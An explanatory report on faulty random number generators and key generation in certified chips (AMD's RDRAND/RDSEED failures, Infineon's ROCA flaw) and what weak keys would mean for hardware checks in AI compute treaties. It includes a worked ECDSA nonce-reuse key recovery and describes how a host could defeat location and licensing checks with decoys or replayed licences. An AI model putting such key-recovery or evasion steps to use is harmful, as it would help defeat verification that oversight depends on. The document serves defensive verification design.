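# Flawed random number and key generation in certified chips, and what it means for treaty verification

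## How a chip makes random numbers and keys, and who certifies them

A chip proves its identity with a private key, a secret number that it stores and never gives out. Such keys may one day be used to verify treaties. An agreement limiting the training of AI models would need a way to check what the processors in a distant data centre are doing, and one proposal is to have the processors use their keys to sign statements about themselves. The treaty party that holds the chips is the host, and the party or body that checks them is the inspector. The inspector can rely on a signature only if nothing but the chip could have made it, which depends on the random numbers used to make the key and the procedure that turned them into a key.

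Random number generation and key generation have both failed in products on sale. *0xFFFFFFFF is the loneliest number that you'll ever do* (Leichter, 2019), a post to a cryptography mailing list, reported that AMD's Ryzen 3000 processors, which use the company's Zen 2 design, had a random number instruction that signalled success but returned the same value every time. *ROCA* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) showed that security chips from the German manufacturer Infineon made keys of a common type, RSA, whose secret half an attacker could compute from the public half. The flaw had been present since at least 2012, and some of the affected chips held demanding security certificates.

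The AMD processors had a broken supply of random numbers, but the Infineon chips may have had a good one. Nemec and colleagues stress that the Infineon flaw does not depend on a weak or faulty generator, and it affected every RSA key that a vulnerable chip produced. The Infineon chips could therefore have passed tests of their random numbers, while even a careful reading of a key-making program would not have revealed the fault in the AMD processors. A reviewer has to check both the random numbers and the program that turns them into keys.

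### From noise to number

Cryptographers measure unpredictability in bits of entropy. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses a cautious version called min-entropy, which depends only on the attacker's best guess. If the most likely outcome has probability p, the min-entropy is −log₂ p. A circuit that outputs eight bits at a time has 256 possible values. If all of them are equally likely, p is 1/256 and the min-entropy is 8 bits. If a bias makes the most likely value appear once in 32 draws, the min-entropy drops to 5 bits, although the output is still eight bits long and the other 255 values still appear. AMD's faulty instruction had p = 1, so its min-entropy was zero however many bits it output.

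Two consequences of the definition matter for inspection. Barker, Kelsey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Recommendation for Random Bit Generator (RBG) Constructions* that entropy is a property of the process that produced a number, not of any single output. Even a sound generator will return 0xFFFFFFFF (32 ones in a row) about once in 4.3 billion draws of 32 bits, so nobody can tell how unpredictable a key was by looking at that key alone. NIST's 2018 *Recommendation for the Entropy Sources Used for Random Bit Generation* (SP 800-90B) also defines entropy relative to what the observer already knows, so a number with 256 bits of entropy for a stranger has none for a manufacturer who kept a copy.

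A chip's random numbers start as electrical noise in its transistors. Intel (2025) describes the process in its guide for programmers, and other designs are similar in outline. A circuit called the noise source, which runs on its own timing, turns the noise into a stream of raw bits. These bits tend to be slightly biased towards 0 or 1, or correlated with their neighbours, so a conditioner uses the AES cipher to condense each block of 512 into 128 bits of much higher quality.

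Noise is slow to collect, so the chip uses the conditioned bits to seed a deterministic random bit generator (DRBG), an algorithm that turns a short seed into a long stream of random-looking output. Intel's version makes at most 511 blocks of 128 bits, or 1,022 numbers of 64 bits, before it takes a fresh seed. Software collects these numbers with an instruction called RDRAND. A second instruction, RDSEED, is for programs that want to seed their own generators. It reads a separate output that combines fresh conditioned noise with DRBG output, so if the noise source fails unnoticed, the result still has the strength of the DRBG. The conditioner never sends the same value to both the DRBG and the RDSEED output, because a program could then learn the DRBG's seed by running RDSEED.

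A DRBG can hide a weak noise source. Barker and colleagues compare the two stages with dice. A player who sees how the dice lie now cannot predict the next roll, and an attacker who glimpses the state of a noise source soon loses track of it in the same way. But an attacker who learns the internal state of a DRBG can predict all its output until the next reseeding. Cryptography Research's *Analysis of Intel's Ivy Bridge Digital Random Number Generator* (2012) describes this output as purely a function of the seed data. The output looks flawless whatever the seed. If a fault leaves only 2³² possible seeds, the stream will still pass statistical tests, and a 256-bit key taken from it will look like any other. But an attacker who knows the algorithm has only about 4.3 billion candidates to try, few enough for one computer to test easily. According to NIST, if the noise source fails, no other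 component can make up for the missing entropy.

For that reason designers build health tests into the chip to detect a failing noise source. At start-up, Intel's generator runs for a trial period before software can use it, and a self-test feeds deliberately bad bit streams to its checking logic to confirm that the logic rejects them. While the processor runs, further tests compare the noise with a mathematical model of how it should behave, sample by sample and over a window of 65,536 bits. Intel says the generator stops issuing numbers if the source fails. But the tests depend on the designer's guess about how the source is likely to fail, so they may miss other kinds of failure.

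In the last step, the RDRAND instruction passes the number to software. It places the number in one of the processor's registers and sets a one-bit carry flag (CF) to 1 if the number is valid or 0 if none was available. Intel advises programs to try up to ten times, since ten failures in a row would point to a larger fault in the processor. Intel recognises no other indicator of success, so a program has no other warning if the flag is wrong. AMD's Zen 2 processors wrongly set the flag to 1 on every call. In 2025 AMD acknowledged that two forms of the RDSEED instruction on its Zen 5 processors could return zero far too often, also with the flag at 1. Operating systems, including Linux, use these instructions heavily and pass random numbers on to the programs that make keys.

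Dedicated security chips have their own generators rather than using the processor's. The open-source design in OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* has the same stages, from a physical noise source through health tests and a conditioning unit to a buffer that firmware or other hardware reads.

### From number to key

Chips sign with key pairs. The private key makes signatures, and anyone with the matching public key can check them. The chip can quickly compute the public key from its secrets, but the scheme is secure only if nobody can feasibly recover those secrets from the public key.

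In RSA the secrets are two large prime numbers, and the public key is essentially their product. For example, if the secret primes were 61 and 53, the public number would be 3,233. Real keys commonly have 2,048 bits and are the product of two primes of about 1,024 bits each. No one knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to factor such a product when the primes are random. To find each prime, the chip draws a random number, tests whether it is prime, and draws again if it is not. This takes about 350 draws on average if the chip tries only odd numbers of that size. The process is slow on a smartcard, which gives designers a reason to build primes in some quicker way. The flaw in Infineon's on-chip library, RSALib, was the particular structure it gave its primes.

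Elliptic-curve keys need far less processing. The private key is a random whole number below a fixed limit, usually near 2²⁵⁶. The public key is the point the chip reaches by adding a standard starting point on a curve to itself that many times. Designers therefore have little opportunity to take shortcuts when turning the random number into a key, and Nemec and colleagues found nothing wrong with the elliptic-curve keys that the vulnerable Infineon library made.

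ECDSA, the usual elliptic-curve signature method, needs a new secret number, called a nonce, for every signature. If a chip reuses a nonce for two different messages, anyone who sees both signatures can work out the private key. Even a slight bias in the nonces can reveal the key over many signatures. An RSA key generated with good random numbers can keep signing safely after the generator breaks, but an ECDSA key may not, unless the chip derives its nonces from the key and the message instead of drawing them at random.

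### One attestation exchange

Suppose an inspector wants to know whether a processor in the host's data centre is a genuine product of its stated maker, and what firmware it is running. The chip answers with an attestation, a signed statement about itself. Details differ between products, but the exchange goes roughly like this:

1. In the factory the manufacturer puts an identity key into the chip, or has the chip make one. The manufacturer then signs a certificate, a short file that ties the public half of that key to a genuine chip of a given model. This step is provisioning. A root key, which the manufacturer guards closely, certifies the factory's signing key in turn.
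2. The chip makes a second key pair for signing reports, the attestation key, and the identity key vouches for it. In a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores keys and signs reports on the state of a computer, the identity key goes by the name of endorsement key and normally only decrypts. There a certificate authority encrypts a secret to the endorsement key and certifies the attestation key once the chip has sent the secret back.
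3. The inspector draws a fresh random number on their own equipment, the challenge nonce, and sends it to the chip.
4. The chip computes a short fingerprint of its firmware, adds the nonce, signs the two together with the attestation key and returns the result with its certificates.
5. The inspector checks the signature, follows the chain of certificates from the attestation key up to the manufacturer's root key, confirms that the nonce is the one just sent, and compares the fingerprint with a list of permitted firmware.

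The challenge nonce stops the host from replaying an old report, such as one the chip signed before somebody changed the firmware. It is sent in the open and only has to be new, unlike ECDSA's per-signature nonce, which must stay secret permanently.

At the end, the inspector knows that someone holding the attestation key signed a fresh report. The inspector infers that the signer was the chip, but that inference fails if the host or anyone else can compute or copy one of the keys in the chain.

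### Who checks the generator and the keys

Three groups examine how a chip makes random numbers and keys before an inspector does. Their work is easy to confuse because each can truthfully say that the chip has been tested.

The manufacturer's own engineers do post-silicon validation, the testing of finished chips before and after release. Intel built a self-test and a test port into its generator for this, and early slides on the design describe debugging both before and after the silicon exists. Of the three kinds of check, only this one can cover every chip made. Outsiders see the results only when a company chooses to share them, as happened when Cryptography Research examined Intel's first design in 2012 and asked whether any feasible method could tell its output from perfect randomness.

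Product certification relies on accredited outside laboratories. Under Common Criteria, the international scheme, the vendor writes down what the product is supposed to protect and against what sort of attacker, and the laboratory evaluates the product against that document. The Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL), from 1 to 7, records how deeply the laboratory looked into design, testing and development. Buyers often mistake it for a measure of the product's strength. FIPS 140 is the American and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules, which may be chips, circuit boards or software. Laboratories test the module, and a joint programme of the two governments reviews their findings and issues the certificate. A separate NIST programme checks that the module's algorithms give the right answers. Nemec and colleagues found the flaw they reported in devices with FIPS 140-2 certificates and in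 devices with Common Criteria certificates at EAL 5+, where the plus sign marks requirements beyond those of the level.

Entropy source validation (ESV) is the narrowest and newest check. The laboratory tests only the noise source and the parts around it, against SP 800-90B. The applicant submits at least a million raw samples, taken before any conditioning, and a written argument for why the circuit is unpredictable. The source must also be restarted 1,000 times, with 1,000 samples taken after each restart, because some circuits produce much the same bits each time they power up. The laboratory estimates the entropy, and NIST reviews the results. The programme opened in April 2022, according to *Entropy Source Validation (ESV) Certificate Issued for the Intel DRNG* by atsec, the laboratory that tested Intel's generator. Makers of several products can cite the same certificate without repeating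 the tests, as NIST's *Entropy Validation Announcements* explains.

Intel lists entropy and algorithm certificates as preconditions for FIPS 140 validation and for Common Criteria evaluation under the American scheme. NIST's *Entropy Validations* (2016), a web page updated in May 2026, says that the agency's programme also accepts submissions for complete random bit generators, including the DRBG, and that laboratories will be able to seek a separate certificate for them. That certificate will cover the whole generator, whereas Intel's first entropy certificate covered only the SP 800-90B components. Entropy certificates apply only to named products, and one of Intel's lists individual Xeon and Core models. Intel invites customers to contact it about obtaining a certificate for a processor that isn't listed on one.

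For a treaty, the most important part of NIST's entropy standard may be its assumption that the developer understands the noise source and "has made a good-faith effort" to build a suitable one. This is reasonable when a government agency buys from a supplier who wants the product to work. It is less reasonable when a host makes its own chips and would gain from keys it can predict, especially since the host would also supply the million samples for testing. An entropy certificate also does not cover what happens to the numbers afterwards. An Infineon chip with a sound noise source could have earned one and still made RSA keys that outsiders could break.

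## Which treaty checks fail if a chip's keys or random numbers are weak

No international agreement in force relies on keys inside chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed twenty mechanisms for governing AI through hardware and placed the international proposals at the "conceptual or early negotiation stage". National rules have gone further. At the end of November 2026, the American chipmaker Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies which chips they hold and where. The tool covers more than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*.

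The US Congress is also considering a Chip Security Act, which would make chipmakers track advanced processors and tell the government if they suspect that prohibited users have them, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. The Act would not require keys, because the committee text that Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* defines a "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to include periodic on-site audits.

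For a treaty, the evidence is a set of designs, and the reviewer has to work out from each design what it needs from a chip's random numbers.

### What each proposal needs from the chip

The simplest proposal is a registry that would track every advanced chip from the factory to its destruction, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Anyone can copy a serial number, so to match a chip to its entry, inspectors need something that only that chip can do. In most designs, this is signing with its identity key.

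Some designs would also use random numbers to identify chips. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) suggests that a chip without an identifier could generate a random one and store it, and warns that if owners could alter identifiers, one permit might serve thousands of chips. A poor generator could accidentally give different chips the same identifier. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data centre processors in 2023. If 4 million chips drew their identifiers or keys from only 2³² possibilities, about 1,900 pairs would match by chance.

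Location checks test whether a chip is where the registry puts it. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sets out the leading scheme. Servers in known places, called landmarks, send the chip a challenge, which it signs and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that spent 5 milliseconds on the way came from at most 1,000 kilometres away. Using several landmarks narrows down the region. Brass and Aarne think software alone could do this on existing kinds of chip, for less than a million dollars over several years.

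The timing limits how far away the device that signed the reply can be, but that device need not be the chip. Brass and Aarne say the scheme assumes the chip can keep its key secret. A host with a copy of the key could send the chip abroad and leave a cheap computer at the declared address to answer every challenge on time. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) calls this computer a decoy. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

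A host without the key can still cheat, though with more difficulty, by delaying replies to blur the chip's position or leasing a private fibre line to make the chip seem nearer. Brass and Aarne cite an experiment in which added delay shifted an apparent location by up to 1,000 kilometres with a 74% chance of escaping detection. These methods need constant upkeep and can produce inconsistent results, whereas a decoy with the right key gives consistent results because its timings are genuine and come from the right place.

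The inspector also needs good random numbers, because each challenge has to be unpredictable as well as new. If the host can guess a challenge, a distant chip can sign the reply in advance and an accomplice near the landmark can return it at the right moment. The host could also stockpile attestation reports before changing the firmware.

Offline licensing would make a chip stop working unless somebody keeps authorising it. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small circuits called security blocks into each AI chip. Each block controls some essential operation and refuses to perform it once its usage allowance reaches zero. To refill the allowance:

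1. The block draws a random 128-bit nonce.
2. The chip's owner passes the nonce to an authoriser, which could be a regulator or a group of treaty parties.
3. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid for that nonce.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer wired into the circuit, and adds to the allowance.

The block stores no secret, so the host has nothing to extract. The nonce only has to stop the host from using an old licence again. Petrie considers a million chips with a thousand blocks each, licensed twice a day for five years, and puts the chance that a new nonce matches any past licence at about 10⁻²⁵. (Those inputs multiply to 3.65 trillion licences, not the 36 trillion Petrie gives, so the chance is nearer 10⁻²⁶. Nothing depends on the difference.)

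If a weak generator could produce only 2³² different nonces, a host with 10,000 chips would collect 7.3 billion licences in a year and could answer about four in five new nonces with licences it had stored. If the nonce never changed, as with the numbers from AMD's Zen 2 processors, a single licence would keep the block running indefinitely. Having thousands of blocks protects against an attacker who has to defeat them one at a time, but not against a fault in a shared generator design, which affects all of them at once.

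Petrie notes that the integrity of random number generators "can be difficult to verify" and describes a block that works without one. The block combines a permanent block number with a counter. Each time it uses a licence, it burns an antifuse, a tiny switch that works only once. About 2,000 antifuses would cover daily licences for five years. But burning them requires a high-voltage supply from outside the block, which an attacker might disable. Petrie recommends putting several kinds of block in each chip.

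Workload attestation is the most ambitious of the four proposals. Baker and colleagues propose that chips sign certificates of what they computed, for example that a chip produced a given model from particular code and data. They suggest that secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved firmware, could prevent the host from skipping or deleting certificates. A certificate can be trusted only if the attestation key that signed it is secure.

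A related design, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), gives the job to a separate guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe it as making verifiable claims about what an AI chip has done and will do. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) lists workloads, location and configuration among the things it could verify, so one set of weak keys could undermine several checks at once. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, also provide for clusters of chips with encrypted links between them. Those links need random keys too, but a weak link key would harm the host.

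| Check | Random quantity it needs | What happens if someone can predict it | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Each chip's identity key | A copy passes as the registered chip | A host hiding or swapping chips |
| Timed location check | The chip's identity key | A decoy answers from the declared site | A host that has moved the chip |
| Timed location check | The inspector's challenge | A distant chip signs in advance and an accomplice replies on time | A host that has moved the chip |
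| Offline licensing | The nonce each block draws | Old licences work again | A host running chips without permission |
| Offline licensing | The authoriser's signing key and ECDSA nonces | Outsiders can compute the signing key and issue licences | Any host under the scheme |
| Workload attestation | The chip's attestation key and ECDSA nonces | Anyone with the key can sign a false report | The host, or a rival who wants to incriminate it |
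| Encrypted links between chips | The keys for each session | Eavesdroppers can read models and data | Spies, at the host's expense |

### When the owner is the adversary

In ordinary security, a weak key harms the chip's owner. If the key in a bank card or identity card is easy to compute, a thief can impersonate the holder, so both the holder and the issuer want the fault repaired. They report odd behaviour, install updates and replace the card.

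Under a treaty, a chip's owner may want the flaw to remain. An owner who can compute its chips' keys can answer checks in place of chips that are elsewhere or running something forbidden, so it has no reason to report the flaw and some reason to delay the repair. It also keeps the chips in its own buildings and can work on them for years. Brass and Aarne sort attackers into three classes by their resources and fear of discovery. They place the harder cases of treaty verification in the top class, where attackers spend heavily and do not care whether anyone notices. Petrie mainly considers a secret non-governmental project with about a billion dollars, and treats a state that may have helped design or make the chips as a more ambitious threat model, though such a state is the obvious threat under a treaty.

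Most writing on this threat is about extracting keys from a chip. Tee and Happel point out that Nvidia did not design its Confidential Computing feature, which holds the keys now used to identify its processors, to resist advanced physical attacks, which could use focused ion beams or laser scanning microscopes. Such an attack takes expensive equipment and work on each chip, and it may leave marks. Ansari therefore argues that treaty hardware only has to show afterwards that somebody opened it, as the seals of the International Atomic Energy Agency do.

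That standard does not cover a private key that the host has computed from the public key or some signatures. The host doesn't need to open the chip, so the seals stay intact and an inspector finds nothing wrong. The same method works on every chip with the same fault. For Infineon's flawed RSA keys at common lengths, the cost was well within a state's means.

Weak keys are a risk to the host, because its rivals may be able to compute them too. This risk restrains the host when the flaw is public or another country made the chips. It matters much less if the host made the chips and planted a weakness that only it can use.

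### How one repeated number reveals a signing key

If a chip reuses a nonce when signing with ECDSA, the inspector may be the first party able to compute its private key, because the inspector collects the signatures that would show the reuse.

The calculation uses modular arithmetic, in which only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number n counts. With n = 101, for instance, 105 becomes 4 and −1 becomes 100. Dividing by a number means finding what it must multiply to give the right remainder. A chip with private key d signs a message by first reducing it to a number z. It then picks a secret nonce k, calculates a number r that depends only on k, and computes

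s = (z + r·d) / k

The signature is the pair r and s. An observer who also has the message knows r, s and z. That leaves one equation with two unknowns, k and d, so the observer cannot solve it.

Now suppose the chip signs a second message with the same k. Since r depends only on k, it comes out the same, and anyone who compares the two signatures can see this. Multiplying each equation by k gives

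s₁·k = z₁ + r·d

s₂·k = z₂ + r·d

Subtracting the second from the first removes the private key:

k = (z₁ − z₂) / (s₁ − s₂)

With k known, the first equation gives the key:

d = (s₁·k − z₁) / r

A toy example modulo 101 shows the steps. It assumes r = 5, whereas a real chip would compute r from k on an elliptic curve. The first message has z₁ = 30 and s₁ = 93, and the second has z₂ = 64 and s₂ = 41.

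- z₁ − z₂ is −34, which is 67 modulo 101, and s₁ − s₂ is 52. Since 52 × 11 = 572, which leaves a remainder of 67, k = 11.
- s₁·k is 93 × 11 = 1,023, which leaves 13. Subtracting z₁ gives −17, or 84. Since 5 × 37 = 185, which also leaves 84, d = 37.

The numbers in a real signature are around 2²⁵⁶, but the steps are the same and a computer finishes them almost instantly.

An attacker who can guess k needs only one signature, even if k never repeats, because the last formula uses only one message. If k has just 2³² possible values, the attacker can try each one and check the resulting private key against the chip's public key. If a program took its nonces directly from AMD's faulty Zen 2 instruction, its first signature would have exposed its private key to anyone who knew about the fault.

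Treaty checks provide good conditions for this attack, which needs two different messages and benefits from many signatures. A fresh challenge makes every message different. A location check every ten minutes would produce 52,560 signatures a year from each chip, and the inspector's archive would hold all of them. The host can record the same replies as they leave its network.

The authoriser's key runs the same risk in offline licensing. On Petrie's figures, it would sign 2 billion licences a day. If one key signed them all and its random number generator looked healthy but supplied only 64 bits of entropy per nonce, a nonce would probably repeat within about three days. Any host that held both licences could then compute the key and issue its own licences. Petrie suggests storing the authoriser's keys in certified hardware, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring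 several parties to sign. Certification gives limited assurance, since the Infineon flaw appeared in certified products. Requiring several signatures would help more, provided that the signers use equipment from different makers, and so would deriving the nonces instead of drawing them at random.

### Forged evidence in both directions

Lawyers and cryptographers value signatures partly because signers cannot plausibly deny them. A weak key removes that protection because someone else could forge a signature to support either a false accusation or a false reassurance.

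Suppose a signed certificate appears to show that a chip in the host's data centre took part in a forbidden training run. If the key is sound, the certificate is strong evidence against the host. If outsiders can compute the key, a rival government could have forged the certificate. An honest host would find it hard to disprove, because the signature is valid and the only evidence against it is the host's own records. A guilty host could also claim forgery, and the inspector could not tell from the signature whether the claim was true. The inspector may also be a suspect, because it has collected enough signatures to recover the key.

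The risk of forgery depends on how the evidence arrived. A reply to a live challenge over the host's own connection almost certainly came from someone inside the host's network, so an outsider would find it difficult to fake one against the host, though the host could easily fake one itself. Stored certificates are easier for outsiders to forge, because inspectors may read them months later and anyone might have written them in the meantime. If both parties recorded each exchange when it took place, that would rule out forgeries made later, but not those by someone who already had the key.

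If a chip's key was flawed from the factory, every report the chip has ever signed becomes open to dispute once researchers publish the flaw. Issuing new keys does not resolve the doubt about the old reports.

### How much the other checks help

One reply is that no serious proposal relies on chip keys alone. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. One is the chip's own security features. Two more use separate devices: network taps that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The last three depend on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think any one layer could verify compliance by itself if fully implemented.

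This is a good reply for large violations. If a host moved 10,000 processors abroad and left decoys to sign for them, the signatures would be valid, but the data centre would draw too little power and carry too little traffic, and a visiting inspector would find empty racks. The host could disguise some of this by running other equipment, but the cost would grow with the number of missing chips.

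Evidence from outside the chip is less convincing for small violations and detailed claims. Ansari notes that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms. Baker and colleagues accept that outside devices suit cases where a fairly small amount of undeclared computing does not matter much. They argue for on-chip checks because every other layer has to infer the chip's behaviour from outside. If inspectors need to know which code ran on which data, a broken attestation key removes the most direct evidence, and nothing else fully replaces it.

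The layers are also less independent than they look. An inspector at a rack still has to establish that a chip is the one in the registry, and if the inspector does this by having the chip sign something, a substitute with a copied key will pass. Taps and sensors need their own keys and random numbers to authenticate their readings, because otherwise the host could feed the inspector false data. Baker and colleagues would build these devices to designs that both sides have examined, using suppliers the inspector trusts, and a small device that does one job is easier to secure than an AI processor. But they concede that dedicated security hardware has a poor record too, citing a graduate student with a laptop who broke Intel's TPM in 2020 despite its high security certification. Buying from a different brand is not enough protection if both brands use the same library.

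Weak keys also help the host evade the verification layers that depend on people. Baker and colleagues argue that defeating a chip's protections takes staff to find flaws, tamper with hardware or change a design in the factory, and that any of them might talk. Computing a weak key takes a few specialists and some computers. The host still needs people to move chips or run a secret project, but far fewer of them have to know how the signatures still pass the checks.

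Tee and Happel propose identifying chips without keys. In their method, the parts of a processor race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they arrive differs slightly from chip to chip. Before sale, the manufacturer records each chip's results for many random starting values, or seeds, and the inspector later asks for the result from one of those seeds again. In a test on 24 Nvidia H200 processors, a single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time.

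A flaw in key generation would not affect this method, but it needs unpredictable seeds from the inspector and a test on many more chips. Tee and Happel also want to know whether heat, transport or age alters the results. For location checks, the bigger obstacle is that a host might speed up the computation. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, so a 1% speedup would gain the host 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal to travel 2,900 kilometres through fibre and back. Tee and Happel acknowledge this danger and say that establishing the method's security would take repeated attempts to break it.

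Most of the alternatives are not ready either. Baker and colleagues expect that hosts could get around both the chip-based and device-based layers until these have been substantially researched and tested. Ansari rates physical inspection as usable now, but it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. If chip keys failed in the early years of an agreement, inspectors would have to depend mainly on site visits, informants and intelligence agencies.

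## Checking the random number source: AMD's failures from 2014 to 2025

Once a reviewer knows which treaty checks depend on a chip's random numbers, they need to find out whether those numbers are random. AMD's processors have an unusually full public record of random number faults, largely because Linux developers discuss them on open mailing lists. Between 2014 and 2025, people outside AMD reported faults in four groups of its chips. All four involve RDRAND or RDSEED, the instructions that ordinary programs use to get random numbers. None of the reports concerns an identity key inside a security chip, but they show what a test of any chip's random source has to cover.

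### Randomness lost after sleep

Leung (2014), in *rdrand instruction fails after resume on AMD family 22 CPU*, told the Linux kernel developers that a recent AMD computer, after waking from sleep, could no longer generate keys or log in to other machines over an encrypted connection. OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, abandoned a 4,096-bit RSA key with the error "too many iterations". That message fits a loop that draws a number, rejects it as out of range and draws again, which cannot succeed if every draw is the same. A program that accepted whatever number it received would have made a predictable key without any error.

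Leung worked around the fault by configuring OpenSSL not to use RDRAND. Two months later an upgrade seemed to fix it, but the kernel developer H. Peter Anvin found that the new version of OpenSSL had simply stopped using RDRAND. Anvin suspected the BIOS, the firmware that sets up a processor when the computer starts. He asked for someone with AMD's documentation to investigate, but the report then sat idle for more than four years.

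The problem resurfaced in May 2019 because newer versions of systemd, the program that starts and manages services on most Linux computers, called RDRAND directly. Some older AMD machines became unusable after sleep, as Phoronix's *Some AMD CPUs Might Lose RdRand Randomness Following Suspend/Resume* (2019) reported. Systemd checked RDRAND's success flag, but the flag indicated success even when the instruction had failed.

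That August, AMD engineer Lendacky (2019) explained in *x86/CPU/AMD* that the BIOS on some machines skipped steps needed to keep RDRAND working after sleep. The accompanying patch cleared the bit that shows software RDRAND is available, but did not repair the instruction. It did this on every chip in two processor families, including those that worked. A program that doesn't check the bit can still run the faulty instruction. The kernel developer Pavel Machek asked why AMD could not tell the kernel how to set up the generator itself. LinuxReviews' *AMD finally submits kernel patch for broken RDRAND on older AMD APUs* concluded that AMD either could not or would not share that information.

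Linux accepted the patch on 19 August 2019, nearly five years after Leung's report. In January 2020, Walton (2020) was still arguing in *Some AMD cpus with RDRAND fail to produce random numbers after suspend/resume* that the fault deserved a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. A reviewer who searched only that catalogue could have missed the fault.

Machek half-seriously called the fault a backdoor. Theodore Ts'o, another kernel developer, replied that neglect was enough to explain it. An inspector could not assume neglect if the host made its own chips, because a program calling the instruction would get the same kind of result from neglect as from sabotage.

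### Ryzen 3000 and a processor that failed on every call

AMD launched its Ryzen 3000 desktop processors, built on the Zen 2 design, in early July 2019. Within a week, Michael Larabel of Phoronix had found that they would not boot newer versions of Linux, according to BetaNews' *AMD Ryzen 3000 causes boot problems for some newer Linux distros* (2019). Engadget's *AMD Ryzen 3000 systems need a BIOS fix for Linux, 'Destiny 2'* (2019) reported that Windows users could not launch the game *Destiny 2*.

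LinuxReviews' *AMD Ryzen 3000 series CPUs can't do Random on boot* traced the Linux failure to RDRAND's stuck output and included a ten-line program that anyone could use to check for the stuck output. Ryzen 1000 and 2000 processors passed the test.

Systemd needs random numbers very early, before the kernel has collected enough entropy, so versions from 240 onwards took them straight from RDRAND. It uses them to create identifiers that must be unique. asahaf (2021) posted a log from a later Ryzen 9 5900X in which systemd repeatedly failed to label services because the label already existed, apparently because identifiers had repeated. The user suspected RDRAND, and telling systemd to stop using it solved the problem, but the cause has not been confirmed.

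Larabel could still start Ubuntu 18.04 on the new processors because that release's older version of systemd did not depend on RDRAND in this way. The computer would have seemed healthy, but any program that called the instruction directly would have received the same worthless number. A normal start-up is therefore not evidence that the generator works.

On 12 July AMD said that it had "identified the root cause" and sent a BIOS fix to motherboard makers. The statement, quoted in PC Gamer's *BIOS updates are coming to fix Destiny 2 and Linux boot issues*, did not name RDRAND or describe the root cause. LinuxReviews' *AMD Ryzen 3000 series CPUs will not be able to boot modern* reports that AMD later promised a fuller solution in a firmware package called AGESA 1003ABB. Biostar released a test version on 30 July, and ASUS released its updates on 12 August. Phoronix's *AMD Ryzen 3000 Series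 Playing Nicely With Latest Linux Distros* confirmed that the updates fixed the boot failure. Since firmware alone repaired RDRAND, the noise source itself was probably sound.

Linux distributors did not have to wait, because systemd's developers had written a patch for the sleep fault in May. It rejected all zeros and all ones as suspicious and turned to another source. Launchpad's *AMD Ryzen 3000 series fails to boot* notes that a sound 32-bit generator produces one of those values only twice in 2³² draws on average, so the filter rejects very few valid values. The patch also worked on Ryzen 3000, but only because the new fault happened to produce one of the two rejected values, and it would not have caught a generator stuck on any other number.

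Ryzen 3000, a consumer processor, went on sale before NIST began validating noise sources, so its generator cannot have held an entropy certificate when it failed. The failure is evidence about AMD's own testing before release, since a ten-line program run once on a finished chip would have found it.

### Cyan Skillfish, where only RDSEED was broken

AMD's 2019 fix did not cover every Zen 2 chip. In *x86/rdrand*, Paulyshka (2025) reported in March that RDSEED was broken on Cyan Skillfish, a Zen 2 processor found on AMD's BC-250 board. RDSEED returned all ones, with the flag at 1, on every read on each of the three or more boards Paulyshka tried. RDRAND worked normally. Desktop programs that used RDSEED became nearly unusable, and AMD had released no update to the microcode, the low-level code inside a processor that a manufacturer can revise after sale.

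This chip would have passed a test of RDRAND alone. RDRAND's healthy output makes it likely that the noise source was working and that the fault lay on the separate path to RDSEED, but this is not certain because a DRBG can hide a poor seed.

Linux adopted Paulyshka's patch, which hides RDSEED on this one chip and leaves RDRAND available, on 8 July 2025. Later that month Beulich (2025), in *x86/AMD*, posted a matching patch for Xen, a program that runs several virtual machines on one computer. Inside a branch that runs only for processor family 17h, the posted code mistakenly checked whether the family number was 47h, which is the chip's model number. That check could never succeed, so the patch as posted would have left RDSEED available. Xen's developers may well have corrected the error before adopting the patch, but it shows that an announced workaround may not work.

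### Zen 5 and a fault that appeared under load

In the earlier failures, every number was bad once the fault began, but on Zen 5, the next AMD design to fail, most numbers were fine. Price (2025), in *x86/amd*, found that RDSEED could return zero in more than 10% of the reads it marked as successful by setting the flag to 1. To reproduce the fault, Price ran two threads for each processor core. One thread called RDSEED continuously, while the others together filled and repeatedly accessed about 90% of the memory.

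RDSEED can legitimately fail under such pressure, because the chip may run out of fresh noise. In a separate stress test quoted by Anvin (2025), in *x86/amd*, Price found that only 3.48% of RDSEED calls succeeded with one core running and 0.33% with many threads, compared with nearly 100% for RDRAND. A failed read returns zero, and Zen 5 sometimes also set the flag to 1, which wrongly marked the read as a success. If the 10% and 0.33% figures applied at the same time, the chip would have mislabelled only about one failure in 3,000, but genuine successes were so rare that these errors would have made up a tenth of the numbers that programs accepted.

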